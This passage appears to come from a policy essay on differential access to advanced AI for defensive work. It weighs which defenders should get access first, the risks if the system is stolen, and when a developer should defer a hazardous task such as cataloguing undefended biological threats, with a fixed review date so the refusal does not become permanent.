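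Which defenders get a tool first matters more than how many get it. An operating-system maker can protect a billion devices with one update, while a small clinic can protect only itself and may have nobody who can use the tool. So it makes sense to start with the large makers, but the clinic then stays exposed until their fixes reach it. Companies given early access also become attractive targets for spies and thieves.

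Strict limits on access can leave everyone outside the group worse off if thieves steal the system or a rival builds a similar one, because attackers will then have the new capability while most defenders have never seen it. A longer restriction makes this worse unless the group uses the time to protect those outside it. Differential access is therefore easier to justify when the developer can show that coverage is rising among organizations without access.

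### Leaving the task undone

Some tasks will fail both tests even with tight restrictions, and the developer should leave those undone, at least for now. Compiling a full list of the biological threats that current defenses miss may be an example, if no vaccine or drug against them is close and a single leak could do enormous harm.

A developer can reverse a refusal later, unlike a leak. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same point about open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. The developer can reconsider the task when someone invents a new defense, when an old one starts to spread faster, or when a narrower question would be enough. A fixed review date would keep the refusal from becoming permanent through neglect.

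Refusing also carries a risk, because the gaps in the world's defenses exist whether or not an AGI lists them. A natural outbreak may expose them first, or another laboratory may find them. But the AGI can leave the list, which is the more dangerous work, undone and still work on broad defenses that don't need it, such as better ventilation.
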